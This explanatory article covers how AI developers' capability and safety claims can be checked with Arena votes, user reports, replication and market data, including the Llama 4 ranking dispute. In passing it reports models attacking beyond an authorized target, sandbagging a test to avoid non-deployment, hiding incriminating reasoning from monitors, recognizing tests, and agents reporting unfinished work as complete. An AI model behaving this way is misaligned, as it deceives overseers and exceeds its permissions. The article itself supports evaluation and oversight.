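# Checking AI developers' capability and safety claims with crowd votes, user reports, replication and market data

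## Capability claims, safety claims and how outsiders can check them

AI developers announce each new model with claims about what it can do and how safely it behaves. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from tests that the developers design, run and report themselves. Outsiders see little of how a developer trains a model, but they can check its claims against votes from people who compare models blind, reports from users, repeat runs of the published tests, and data on what people buy and use. How much this evidence can establish depends on the kind of claim.

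When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it made both capability and safety claims on one page, the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. It reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks in which an AI system operates a computer. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. OpenAI also tested whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible hacking task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

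The footnotes explain much of how OpenAI obtained the 72.6%. OpenAI used only the OSWorld tasks that work without internet access, and counted partial scores. It reported the best result at any effort setting, which governs how much computation the model spends on a task. It ran its models in a research environment or through the API, the interface other software uses to reach the model, and it warns that ordinary ChatGPT may give slightly different output. The nearest rival in the table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 70.2% under the benchmark's official settings; Anthropic had used modified tasks and grading in one of its own documents. OpenAI's score may well be sound, but it applies to one particular setup. A reader who means to rely on it would want a similar result from someone outside OpenAI, preferably obtained with the product that customers get.

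The 0% is harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test, which used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden token, the "flag". OpenAI added a second flag in the systems surrounding the test, where a model could reach it only by attacking something outside its assignment. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second flag 55.4% of the time (a different effort setting may explain the 48% on the launch page). GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

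That is a large improvement on this test. Yet OpenAI writes that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real-world settings, since the test involved two planted services and an unusual kind of task. OpenAI expanded the card's account of such limits six days after the launch. To conclude that the model generally stays within its authority, a reader would need tests with other tasks and other opportunities to exceed it, and some record of how the model behaves after release.

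The OSWorld score is a capability claim, a developer's public statement that a model can do something, usually given as a test score. The 0% is a safety claim, a public statement that a model does not, or in practice will not, do something harmful. Developers present the evidence for their safety claims mainly in a system card, the document in which they report their tests of a model at release. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers jailbreaks, health advice and deception, among other topics, and includes sections on evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A card can therefore contain outside evidence, but the developer edits it.

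Capability and safety claims usually rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. For tasks like those in OSWorld, a model also needs a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and retries, and the harness affects how well the model performs. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message with instructions that included avoiding excessive test files and following the conventions of the existing code. The message resembles one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says it did not optimize the wording for the test, but anyone who repeats the test without the message is testing something slightly different.

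### Showing that a model can, and that it will not

One good demonstration can confirm that a model can do something. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing. Formalizing a proof means writing it in a language that a computer program can check step by step. Anyone who has the file can run the checker, and if the proof passes, earlier failed attempts don't matter. The file can't confirm how long the work took or how much people helped, so checking those details requires logs or a second run.

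The conditions of a demonstration matter too. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI showed reporters a video of someone directing a computer by voice, which Fortune (2026) described as seamless, "albeit staged". A developer that stages a demonstration chooses the task and can choose which take to show. The same performance on a task that a sceptical visitor had just thought of would be much better evidence. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, which a score like 72.6% measures. To check such a score, an outsider has to run many tasks and count the successes.

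When outsiders test a developer's claim about what a model can do, failure is weaker evidence than success, because they may have used a poor harness or too low an effort setting.

Safety claims, by contrast, are easier to refute than to confirm. One clear violation refutes the claim that a model never does a certain thing, but even a thousand clean runs can't rule out a violation on the next run or in an untested setting. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes the difficulty to the open-endedness that makes these models useful. A model may behave differently when it has memory, access to tools, a role to play or signs that it is being tested, and no laboratory can try every combination. A fault too rare to appear in a test can also occur every day in a product with millions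 of users.

A claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous is a capability claim, but it needs the same caution. CSIS recounts an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which a model taking a chemistry test read in a note that it would not be deployed if it performed too well. The model reasoned that it should answer only some questions correctly. Although a high score on such a test shows ability, a low score could result from inability, weak effort or concealment.

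Developers often claim a lower rate of misbehaviour rather than none. OpenAI told business customers that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as exposing confidential information or deleting data, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of hard business scenarios. The launch page gives the rates as 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for Sol. A customer who loses a database to Astra has not refuted this claim. Someone would have to run comparable scenarios on both models and count the failures to do that, and the benchmark is internal.

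### Four kinds of outside evidence

Blind votes come mainly from Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one; a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Each vote records which answer one person preferred. Anyone who treats the preferred answer as correct is making an inference, which is weak when the voter cannot check the facts. Votes are even weaker evidence about safety, since a harmful tendency may never show in the two answers the voter sees.

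A user report is an unsolicited account of how a model or product behaved. It describes the released product being used for a real task, which few laboratory tests can match. It is direct evidence of one person's experience, but the reader needs other evidence to work out how common that experience is and whether the model, the harness or the request caused it. Developers also turn such reports into tests. OpenAI, for example, measures factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged errors, and cautions that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

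In a replication, an outsider tries to reproduce a developer's published result. The outsider gets a score for one version of the model in one harness, with whatever access the developer allows. A matching score suggests that the developer ran its test competently and reported it honestly, but does not show that the test measures anything users care about. Some outsiders prefer to run new tests. Vals AI, which publishes *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, runs all of its own evaluations and creates many of the benchmarks. This makes it independent of the developer's choice of test, but a different result on a different test neither confirms nor refutes the developer's original score.

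A market signal is evidence of quality inferred from what people buy, use, abandon or bet on. Sales and usage figures record decisions on which people spent money or time, but quality is only one reason for those decisions. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed better results and also set input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If usage rose afterwards, an observer could not tell from the rise alone which change had caused it. The price in a prediction market reflects what traders expect to happen under the market's settlement rule, which may have little to do with quality.

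### Four questions to ask of a check

The test results a developer publishes often come from a close variant of the model it released. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has safeguards that Mythos lacks. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes a score of 76.3% on a cybersecurity test, which is labeled in the cell as the score for Mythos 5.2, a model organizations must apply to use. If a member of the public asks Fable to do cybersecurity work, the safeguards may flag the request and reroute it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

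Rerouting tasks to another model makes scores harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out, as Newsroom America reported, that Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. Excluding them gives a better measure of the model but a worse measure of what a customer receives. Safety tests can err in the opposite direction and make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI ran its planted-flag test without the released product's safeguards, so the result describes the model's own tendencies and probably overstates what the older model would have done in customer use.

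A benchmark score can depend on things other than the ability it is meant to measure. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, longer responses can earn more points whether or not they are more useful. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score drops from 68.2 to 64.7. Scores can also be inflated when a model has seen the test material in training. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because those flaws might have been in the models' training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra still led on that version, but its score fell to 39.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 5.5%.

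Broad claims also depend on the choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks that select fields of work by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes fields where they think frontier models will matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They have an interest in promoting their benchmark, but a claim such as "best at professional work" does mean little unless it specifies which professions were tested.

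The developer can distort a result most easily, perhaps without intending to, because it picks the benchmarks, the harness and the effort setting. OpenAI ran its benchmark of business scenarios during training, when a company can still adjust the model in response to the results. It built another test, of whether a model accepts a refusal from an automated reviewer, only after training had ended, so those results could not have influenced training. Developers also make mistakes. On September 22, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores for a misconfiguration. The launch page gives 63.4% for the clinicians' version and the corrected card gives 64.7%, so the error seems to have lowered the score by 1.3 points.

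Outside evidence can also be distorted. Votes and complaints cost almost nothing to produce, so an interested party can supply them in bulk if nobody screens them. Distorting sales figures is expensive. A replication is hard to corrupt without the tester's help, but the developer may control which version of the model the tester gets and for how long. The model can also affect a result by recognizing the test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of that release's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

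The spread between different runs limits how small a fault a check of capability scores can detect. OpenAI reports 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks, while Anthropic lists the same model at 68.1% on the same version. When two published scores for one model differ by 3.5 points, a single re-run is unlikely to settle whether one model leads another by two points.

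Safety claims depend first on the number of trials. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated behavioural audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios. A fault that arose once in 10,000 scenarios would probably not appear in it. Testers compensate by choosing situations likely to provoke the fault, but then they no longer know how often it occurs in ordinary use.

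Measured resistance to attack also depends on whether the test accounts for repeated attempts. Prompt injection is an attempt to redirect a model with instructions hidden in outside material such as a web page. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted it 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, drew on 1,810 curated attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one would succeed within 15 attempts at a scenario. The two figures don't conflict, because the tests used different attacks and counted results differently, but OpenAI's figure alone would give a reader a poor idea of what a patient attacker can achieve.

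The check must also detect a fault when one occurs. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which gave rare faults many more chances to appear, and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It identified misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning, but it reports in the same card that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. The drop in flags could therefore mean that the model misbehaves less or that its reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

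## How Arena turns anonymous votes into a ranking

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By June 2026 its users had cast more than 82 million votes, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. A developer that announces a first place on Arena is citing a statistical ranking based on users' votes rather than its own tests.

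Arena calls each of its blind comparisons a battle. A visitor might ask two unnamed models to explain a clause in a lease, then vote for one answer or call a tie. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't simply reward a favourite company.

Arena excludes some votes from its ranking, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A classifier removes conversations in which the user tried to make a model identify itself (less than 4% of votes), and a cap on votes from very common prompts removes about 10%. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded people whose voting looks statistically arbitrary. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena estimates both effects and removes them from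 the scores.

### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength, written β. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A program estimates all the models' strengths together, looking for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. If A won 60% of its battles with B, and there were no other votes, the best-fitting difference in strength would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If B also won 60% of its battles with C, A's predicted chance of beating C would be 69%, even if A and C had never been compared. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair. However, the method assumes that strength has only one dimension.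 A model that writes well and codes badly gets a single number, which depends on how often users ask for writing and how often they ask for code.

Arena then multiplies the strengths by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adds a constant. The resulting scores, S, look like the Elo ratings of chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A constant added to every score cancels out, so only the gaps between scores have meaning. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 15-point lead means winning about 52%. These percentages count a tie as half a win for each side, and ties have made up more than a third of the votes in some of Arena's past data. Arena calculates the scores from all the votes together, so the order of the votes makes no difference, whereas chess ratings usually change after each game or event.

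Because a score is an estimate from a sample of votes, Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with it. Until July 2025, it computed the intervals by bootstrapping: it drew at random from the real votes to make many new datasets, scored the models on each, and measured how much the scores varied. It now gets nearly the same intervals from a formula, with much less computation. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many votes.

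A new model has few votes, which widens its interval and can also skew its rank. Michigan Engineering (2025) describes a study in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons; otherwise a newcomer could look stronger than it was. In July 2025, Arena changed its method to give more weight to rare kinds of battles. This reduces the imbalance, but it also widens the intervals and can't make up for missing votes.

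The confidence interval around a score accounts only for random variation in which votes were collected. If voters consistently favour long answers, more votes make the score more precise without making it a better measure of quality.

### What first place was worth in September 2026

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, gives the text leaderboard for August 31 to September 6. The table below adds calculations of how often voters can be expected to prefer the leader, Claude Fable 5, to each rival, and of the best rank each model could have under Arena's rule for uncertainty.

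| Model | Score | Votes | Expected wins for Fable 5 | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | 27,189 | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 1505 ±4 | 72,099 | 50.3% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | 1504 ±11 | 2,906 | 50.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (high effort) | 1502 ±4 | 60,103 | 50.7% | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (extra-high effort) | 1499 ±10 | 3,240 | 51.2% | 1 |
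| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ±3 | 76,015 | 51.3% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ±4 | 61,238 | 51.9% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 1494 ±9 | 5,125 | 51.9% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | 1493 ±5 | 35,174 | 52.0% | 3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ±5 | 24,064 | 52.2% | 4 |

Arena finds a model's best possible rank by counting the models whose whole interval lies above its own and adding one. It finds the worst possible rank by counting the other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own and adding one. Fable 5's interval runs from 1502 to 1512, and five others in the top ten reach above 1502, so its best possible rank was first and its worst was sixth or lower. Six models from Anthropic, Meta and Google could each have been first. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost less than a tenth as much to use as Fable 5.

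Arena's rule tends to produce ties because it combines the worst case for one model with the best case for all its rivals. If the two estimates are independent, Fable 5's 13-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was probably ahead. But voters would prefer it in only about 52 out of 100 battles, a difference few customers would notice.

First place meant more on that week's web development leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra entered at 1797 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 1762, while Claude Opus 5 was third at 1688. The gap between first and third implies that voters would choose Astra's work over Opus 5's about 65% of the time. But Astra had only 1,199 votes, and its interval of ±24 overlapped with Fable 5.1's. The claim that Astra beat Opus 5 was therefore much better supported than the claim that it was number one.

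A launch claim of "number one" is therefore hard to interpret without the board, the date and the interval. Arena runs separate leaderboards for text, search, images and other uses, with dozens of categories, and a developer can advertise whichever one it leads. The date matters because the set of ranked models changes. Fable 5 led the text leaderboard before GPT-6 Astra was added on September 11. Since July 2026 Arena has also published AutoEval scores, which its *Product Changelog* introduced as rankings by models trained on past votes. These scores are available before enough people have voted on a new model, so a developer that quotes one at launch is quoting a forecast of how people will vote.

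### Correcting for length and formatting

Arena introduced style control in 2024 because long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes, and a developer could climb the ranking by training a model to produce them. The method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in formatting such as headings, lists and bold type:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γd)))

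Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. In practice, each style feature has its own d and γ. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of their battles. If longer answers have a similar advantage in battles between other models, the fit attributes the extra wins to length and gives the two models equal strength. LMArena, as Arena was then called, published the code for both the ordinary and the style-controlled rankings in December 2025.

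When a model's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, style control takes away credit the model earned. It also misses features that a program can't easily count, such as a confident tone or flattery. In August 2025 Arena left its search leaderboard uncorrected while it studied the issue, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

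### What the crowd can and cannot judge

In 2024, Arena's founders expected that their voters were mostly AI hobbyists and researchers, and about 77% of prompts were in English. The site has since grown to more than 10 million visitors a month, so that description may be out of date. When Arena sorted prompts by difficulty in November 2025, it classed about a third as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level. A law firm would learn more from Arena's separate ranking for legal and government prompts than from the overall one, though that ranking is based on fewer votes.

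The founders also compared the crowd's votes with those of experts, who were Berkeley graduate students. The experts saw the answers without the models' names and checked facts with a search engine. Crowd and expert agreed on 72% to 83% of battles, while two experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. That is a good result for the crowd, but each battle was between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two much weaker models, so the better answer was often obvious. Voters choosing between two of the top ten models in September 2026 had a harder task.

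Surge AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, is far more critical. Its reviewers examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The winning answer in one battle included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge argues that voters skim for about two seconds and reward length, bold headings and emojis, and that developers who chase votes will therefore train models to give answers that merely look right.

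The cake pan example shows that a confident error can win a vote, but the 52% figure is harder to use. Careful people often disagree when two answers are about equally good, so the figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which Surge's reviewers disagree with each other. Arena does have a filter for arbitrary voters, contrary to Surge's complaint that it has no quality control, but the filter doesn't catch sincere voters who get the facts wrong. Surge also competes with Arena, and its public benchmarks help it sell data and evaluation services, as the market-research firm Sacra notes in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*.

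Arena has produced better evidence on accuracy. In July 2026 it sampled about 170,000 battles, split the answers into individual factual claims, and had AI agents search the web to estimate the probability that each claim was true. The agents checked more than 2 million claims and judged 87% of those on the text leaderboard to be true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster, which would make the share lower, but voters clearly have many errors to catch.

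Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters like a model and how accurate it is, which suggests that voters don't reliably catch errors. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's models generally rose or held steady, Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, tenth in the September table, fell sharply. A high score on the default leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, though it remains good evidence that people like its answers.

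Arena now offers a combined ranking that gives accuracy a default weight of 25%, but users have to switch it on. The accuracy measure averages over the claims in an answer, so one dangerous error among nine trivial truths lowers the score only slightly, and a model loses nothing on this measure by making no factual claims. Arena relies on the human votes to penalize unhelpful answers. It also defends some of the voters' taste for style, since formatting and clear prose help people understand an answer, but it worries that polish may hide errors. Unlike style control, the accuracy measure tests for those errors directly.

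### Scoring agents by what happens

Paired votes work better for short answers than for long jobs in which a model runs commands, writes files and searches the web, because few users would review two finished versions of a software project to cast a vote. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which randomly assigns a model to direct each session and tracks how the work goes. Users gave it 160,480 tasks in one week, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research, and 10.6% planning and brainstorming.

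At launch, Arena combined five signals. Three came from the user: a final click on an approve or disapprove button, whether praise outnumbered complaints, and whether the user accepted the model's attempts to fix mistakes. The other two came from the computer: how quickly the model recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist. For each signal, Arena takes the average outcome with a given model and subtracts the average across a baseline mix of models, usually with equal weights:

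net improvement of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome across the baseline

Arena assigns models at random, so each model gets a similar mix of tasks, and a persistent difference in outcomes is likely to come from the model. If users chose their own models, those with the hardest tasks might pick the strongest model and make it look worse.

Even in a randomized comparison, the results depend on how the measures are defined. Arena's original measure of recovery looked only at sessions in which a command had failed, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The measure of response to corrections had the same flaw. Both measures also lost some of the benefit of random assignment, because a model's own mistakes determined which of its sessions counted. Arena rewrote the two measures in September and October 2026, and many models' results on the recovery measure shifted.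 It revised the definitions again on November 18. Differences between Agent Arena scores from June and December may therefore reflect changes in the measures as well as in the models.

The revised measure of failed commands uses an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' work. In September 2026 Arena reported that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses. That bias arises when a judge chooses between answers, and it may be smaller when the judge only decides whether a command failed.

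Signals from users are again limited by what users can see. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete. A user who doesn't notice may well click "approve", and the session will count as a success. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index to detect such false reports, among other failures.

### Paid by the companies it ranks

Arena's public site is free. Since September 2025 the company has sold AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed performance analyses based on Arena users' votes and conversations. By June 2026 its annualized revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, had reached $100 million. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, notes that customers pay by use rather than by subscription, so sales could fall quickly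 if they ran fewer tests. In October investors put in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Some of the companies that Arena ranks also pay it. Arena could favour them without altering a score, because it decides how often each model appears in battles and how many private variants (unreleased versions under code names) a developer may test. A generous limit on private variants helps the developers that test most, even if the same limit applies to everyone.

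Arena answers that its process is open and its voters are independent. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, points to the company's published ranking code and data and concludes that "anyone can audit our leaderboard". Blind voting also makes it hard for Arena or a customer to steer an honest voter towards a particular company. Sacra adds that Arena has a commercial reason to behave well, because the public leaderboard is its main asset and loses its value if customers stop trusting it.

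These are good arguments against crude favouritism, but they are weaker against small advantages that outsiders can't see. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so an outsider can check the calculation on that sample but can't reproduce the current scores or examine all the votes Arena excluded. Arena has also begun to compete on its own leaderboard. In October 2026 it advertised Max, its service for routing tasks among models, as matching the best performers in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost. Arena wrote the rules for the comparison it is using to sell Max, and ran it.

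## The Llama 4 ranking and the model that was not released

In April 2025 Meta advertised a new model with the Arena score of a different version of that model. The votes were genuine, so a confidence interval could not have revealed the substitution. Users noticed it when they compared the model they had used on Arena with the one they could download.

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on April 5 as open weights, so anyone could download the trained models and run them. In its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score earned second place. The sentence was accurate, but the word "experimental" was the only hint that Meta was not releasing the model that scored 1417.

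People who ran Maverick on other services soon reported that it behaved very differently from the Llama 4 on Arena, even with the instructions Meta recommended. A reviewer found the explanation in Meta's own post, which showed that people on Arena had voted for a different model. The review, Interconnects' *Llama 4*, called the Arena results "fake", which is too strong because the votes came from real people.

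Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed the uneven quality to other companies' software, which he said would need several days to run the new models properly. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Software faults may explain some of the complaints, but not why the Arena version differed from the released one. Meta had a better defence under Arena's rules, which did not specifically forbid customized models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta had also entered this one under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

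Arena responded on April 8 that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In these battles, Llama 4 consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

Arena then tested the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd by April 12. The Decoder cautioned that many of the models were only a few points apart, so the fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality. Formatting alone probably doesn't explain that difference, because the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth when Arena's style control corrected for length and formatting. The rest of its advantage may have come from things the correction doesn't measure, such as tone, or from better answers.

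Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving to start his own company and had had little to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account fits the Arena episode, but he did not run the tests himself.

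This check worked quickly because the weights were public. Users could compare the two versions, and Arena could run the released one without Meta's help. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own servers, users might still have noticed a difference, but Meta would have controlled both versions they were comparing.

### A study by a competitor

At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Llama 4 was part of a wider pattern in which a few large developers tested many private variants on Arena and published only the best. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study because Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models less often than its proprietary rivals. Their co-authors came from the Allen Institute for AI and universities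 including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Cohere's interest is a reason to examine their interpretations closely, but it matters less for counts that others can repeat.

The researchers assembled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena left the private variants out of its published data, so the researchers also ran a program that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so this should not have affected the ranking. The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta from a smaller sample of the leaderboard for images, bringing its total to 43.

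A model can be wrong about its own origin, and the evidence is thin for some of the 27 variants attributed to Meta. Seven of them, code-named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave only 18 identifying answers in total. But 14 others gave more than 20 such answers each, and LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply. Private testing was certainly common, as LMArena reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

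Developers also get data from Arena, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt users send it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant running and 19.4% with three. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days in the sample, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of battles, while the peak for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. These peaks overstate the usual gap, since each is a developer's highest day in a sample of 100 to 200 battles a day, but a tenfold difference is too large to be chance.

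Old Arena prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively.

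On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model with Arena-like prompts, but MMLU is a poor test of whether it helps elsewhere. Few people would expect practice at conversation to improve a model's exam results, but it might well improve the model's answers to open-ended questions from ordinary customers.

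The researchers' last complaint was that Arena had stopped showing most of its models. They reported that 205 of the 243 had been "silently deprecated", meaning that they averaged 10 or fewer battles in the data for March and April 2025, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 seems to include models that Arena had retired openly, because the paper's percentages for each type of license add up to 205 only if those models are counted. The percentages imply about 167 silent retirements, which is still most of the leaderboard.

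Retiring models can distort a ranking because the mix of prompts changes over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If Arena retired a model in 2023 that was weak in English but excellent in Russian, the model would keep a score from a period when few users prompted it in Russian. Open models were somewhat more exposed to this problem because Arena had stopped showing nearly 90% of them, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

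### What choosing the best score adds

Suppose a developer tests ten variants that voters like equally well. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest score will probably go to a variant that was lucky in its voters and opponents. If the developer publishes only that score, it will tend to be too high, even if every vote is honest.

The size of the error depends on the number of votes and the number of variants. With about 1,200 votes, a score has a standard error of about 10 points, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of about ±20. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average inflation is

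inflation = c × standard error

where c is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 10 variants, c is 1.54, so the best score is about 15 points too high. For 27 variants, c is 2.00 and the inflation is about 20 points. That is more than the 15 points that separated first place from tenth on Arena's text leaderboard in September 2026.

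Real variants are rarely equal. Suppose that their true appeal to voters also varies, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best score will then be further above the average, but most of the lead will be real:

real share = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 80%

The table gives the average results in points, always with a standard error of 10.

| Variants tested | Inflation if all are equal | Inflation if they differ | Real advantage over the average variant if they differ |
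|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 7 | 28 |
| 27 | 20 | 9 | 36 |
| 50 | 22 | 10 | 40 |

With 27 unequal variants, the winner appears to beat the average variant by about 45 points. About 9 of those points come from luck and would disappear with new votes. The other 36 or so reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, so more voting would not remove them.

These are illustrations, not an estimate for Llama 4. Outsiders never saw the scores of Meta's 27 private variants, some of which may have been models of different sizes rather than alternative versions of Maverick. Luck also does not explain the fall from second to 32nd, because Arena ranked two different models.

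### Arena's replies

Several of Arena's objections to the study were right, including one about the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues wrote in a summary box that testing just 10 variants adds about 100 points, but elsewhere in the paper they put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 would require about 27. The paper gives no evidence that real variants differ by either amount.

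The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone inflates the top score. Arena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found that the best one's score was inflated by about 11 points. Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for the same case, using an approximation that runs high. The formula above gives about 14, and ties, which make scores less variable, could account for much of the difference between that and Arena's figure.

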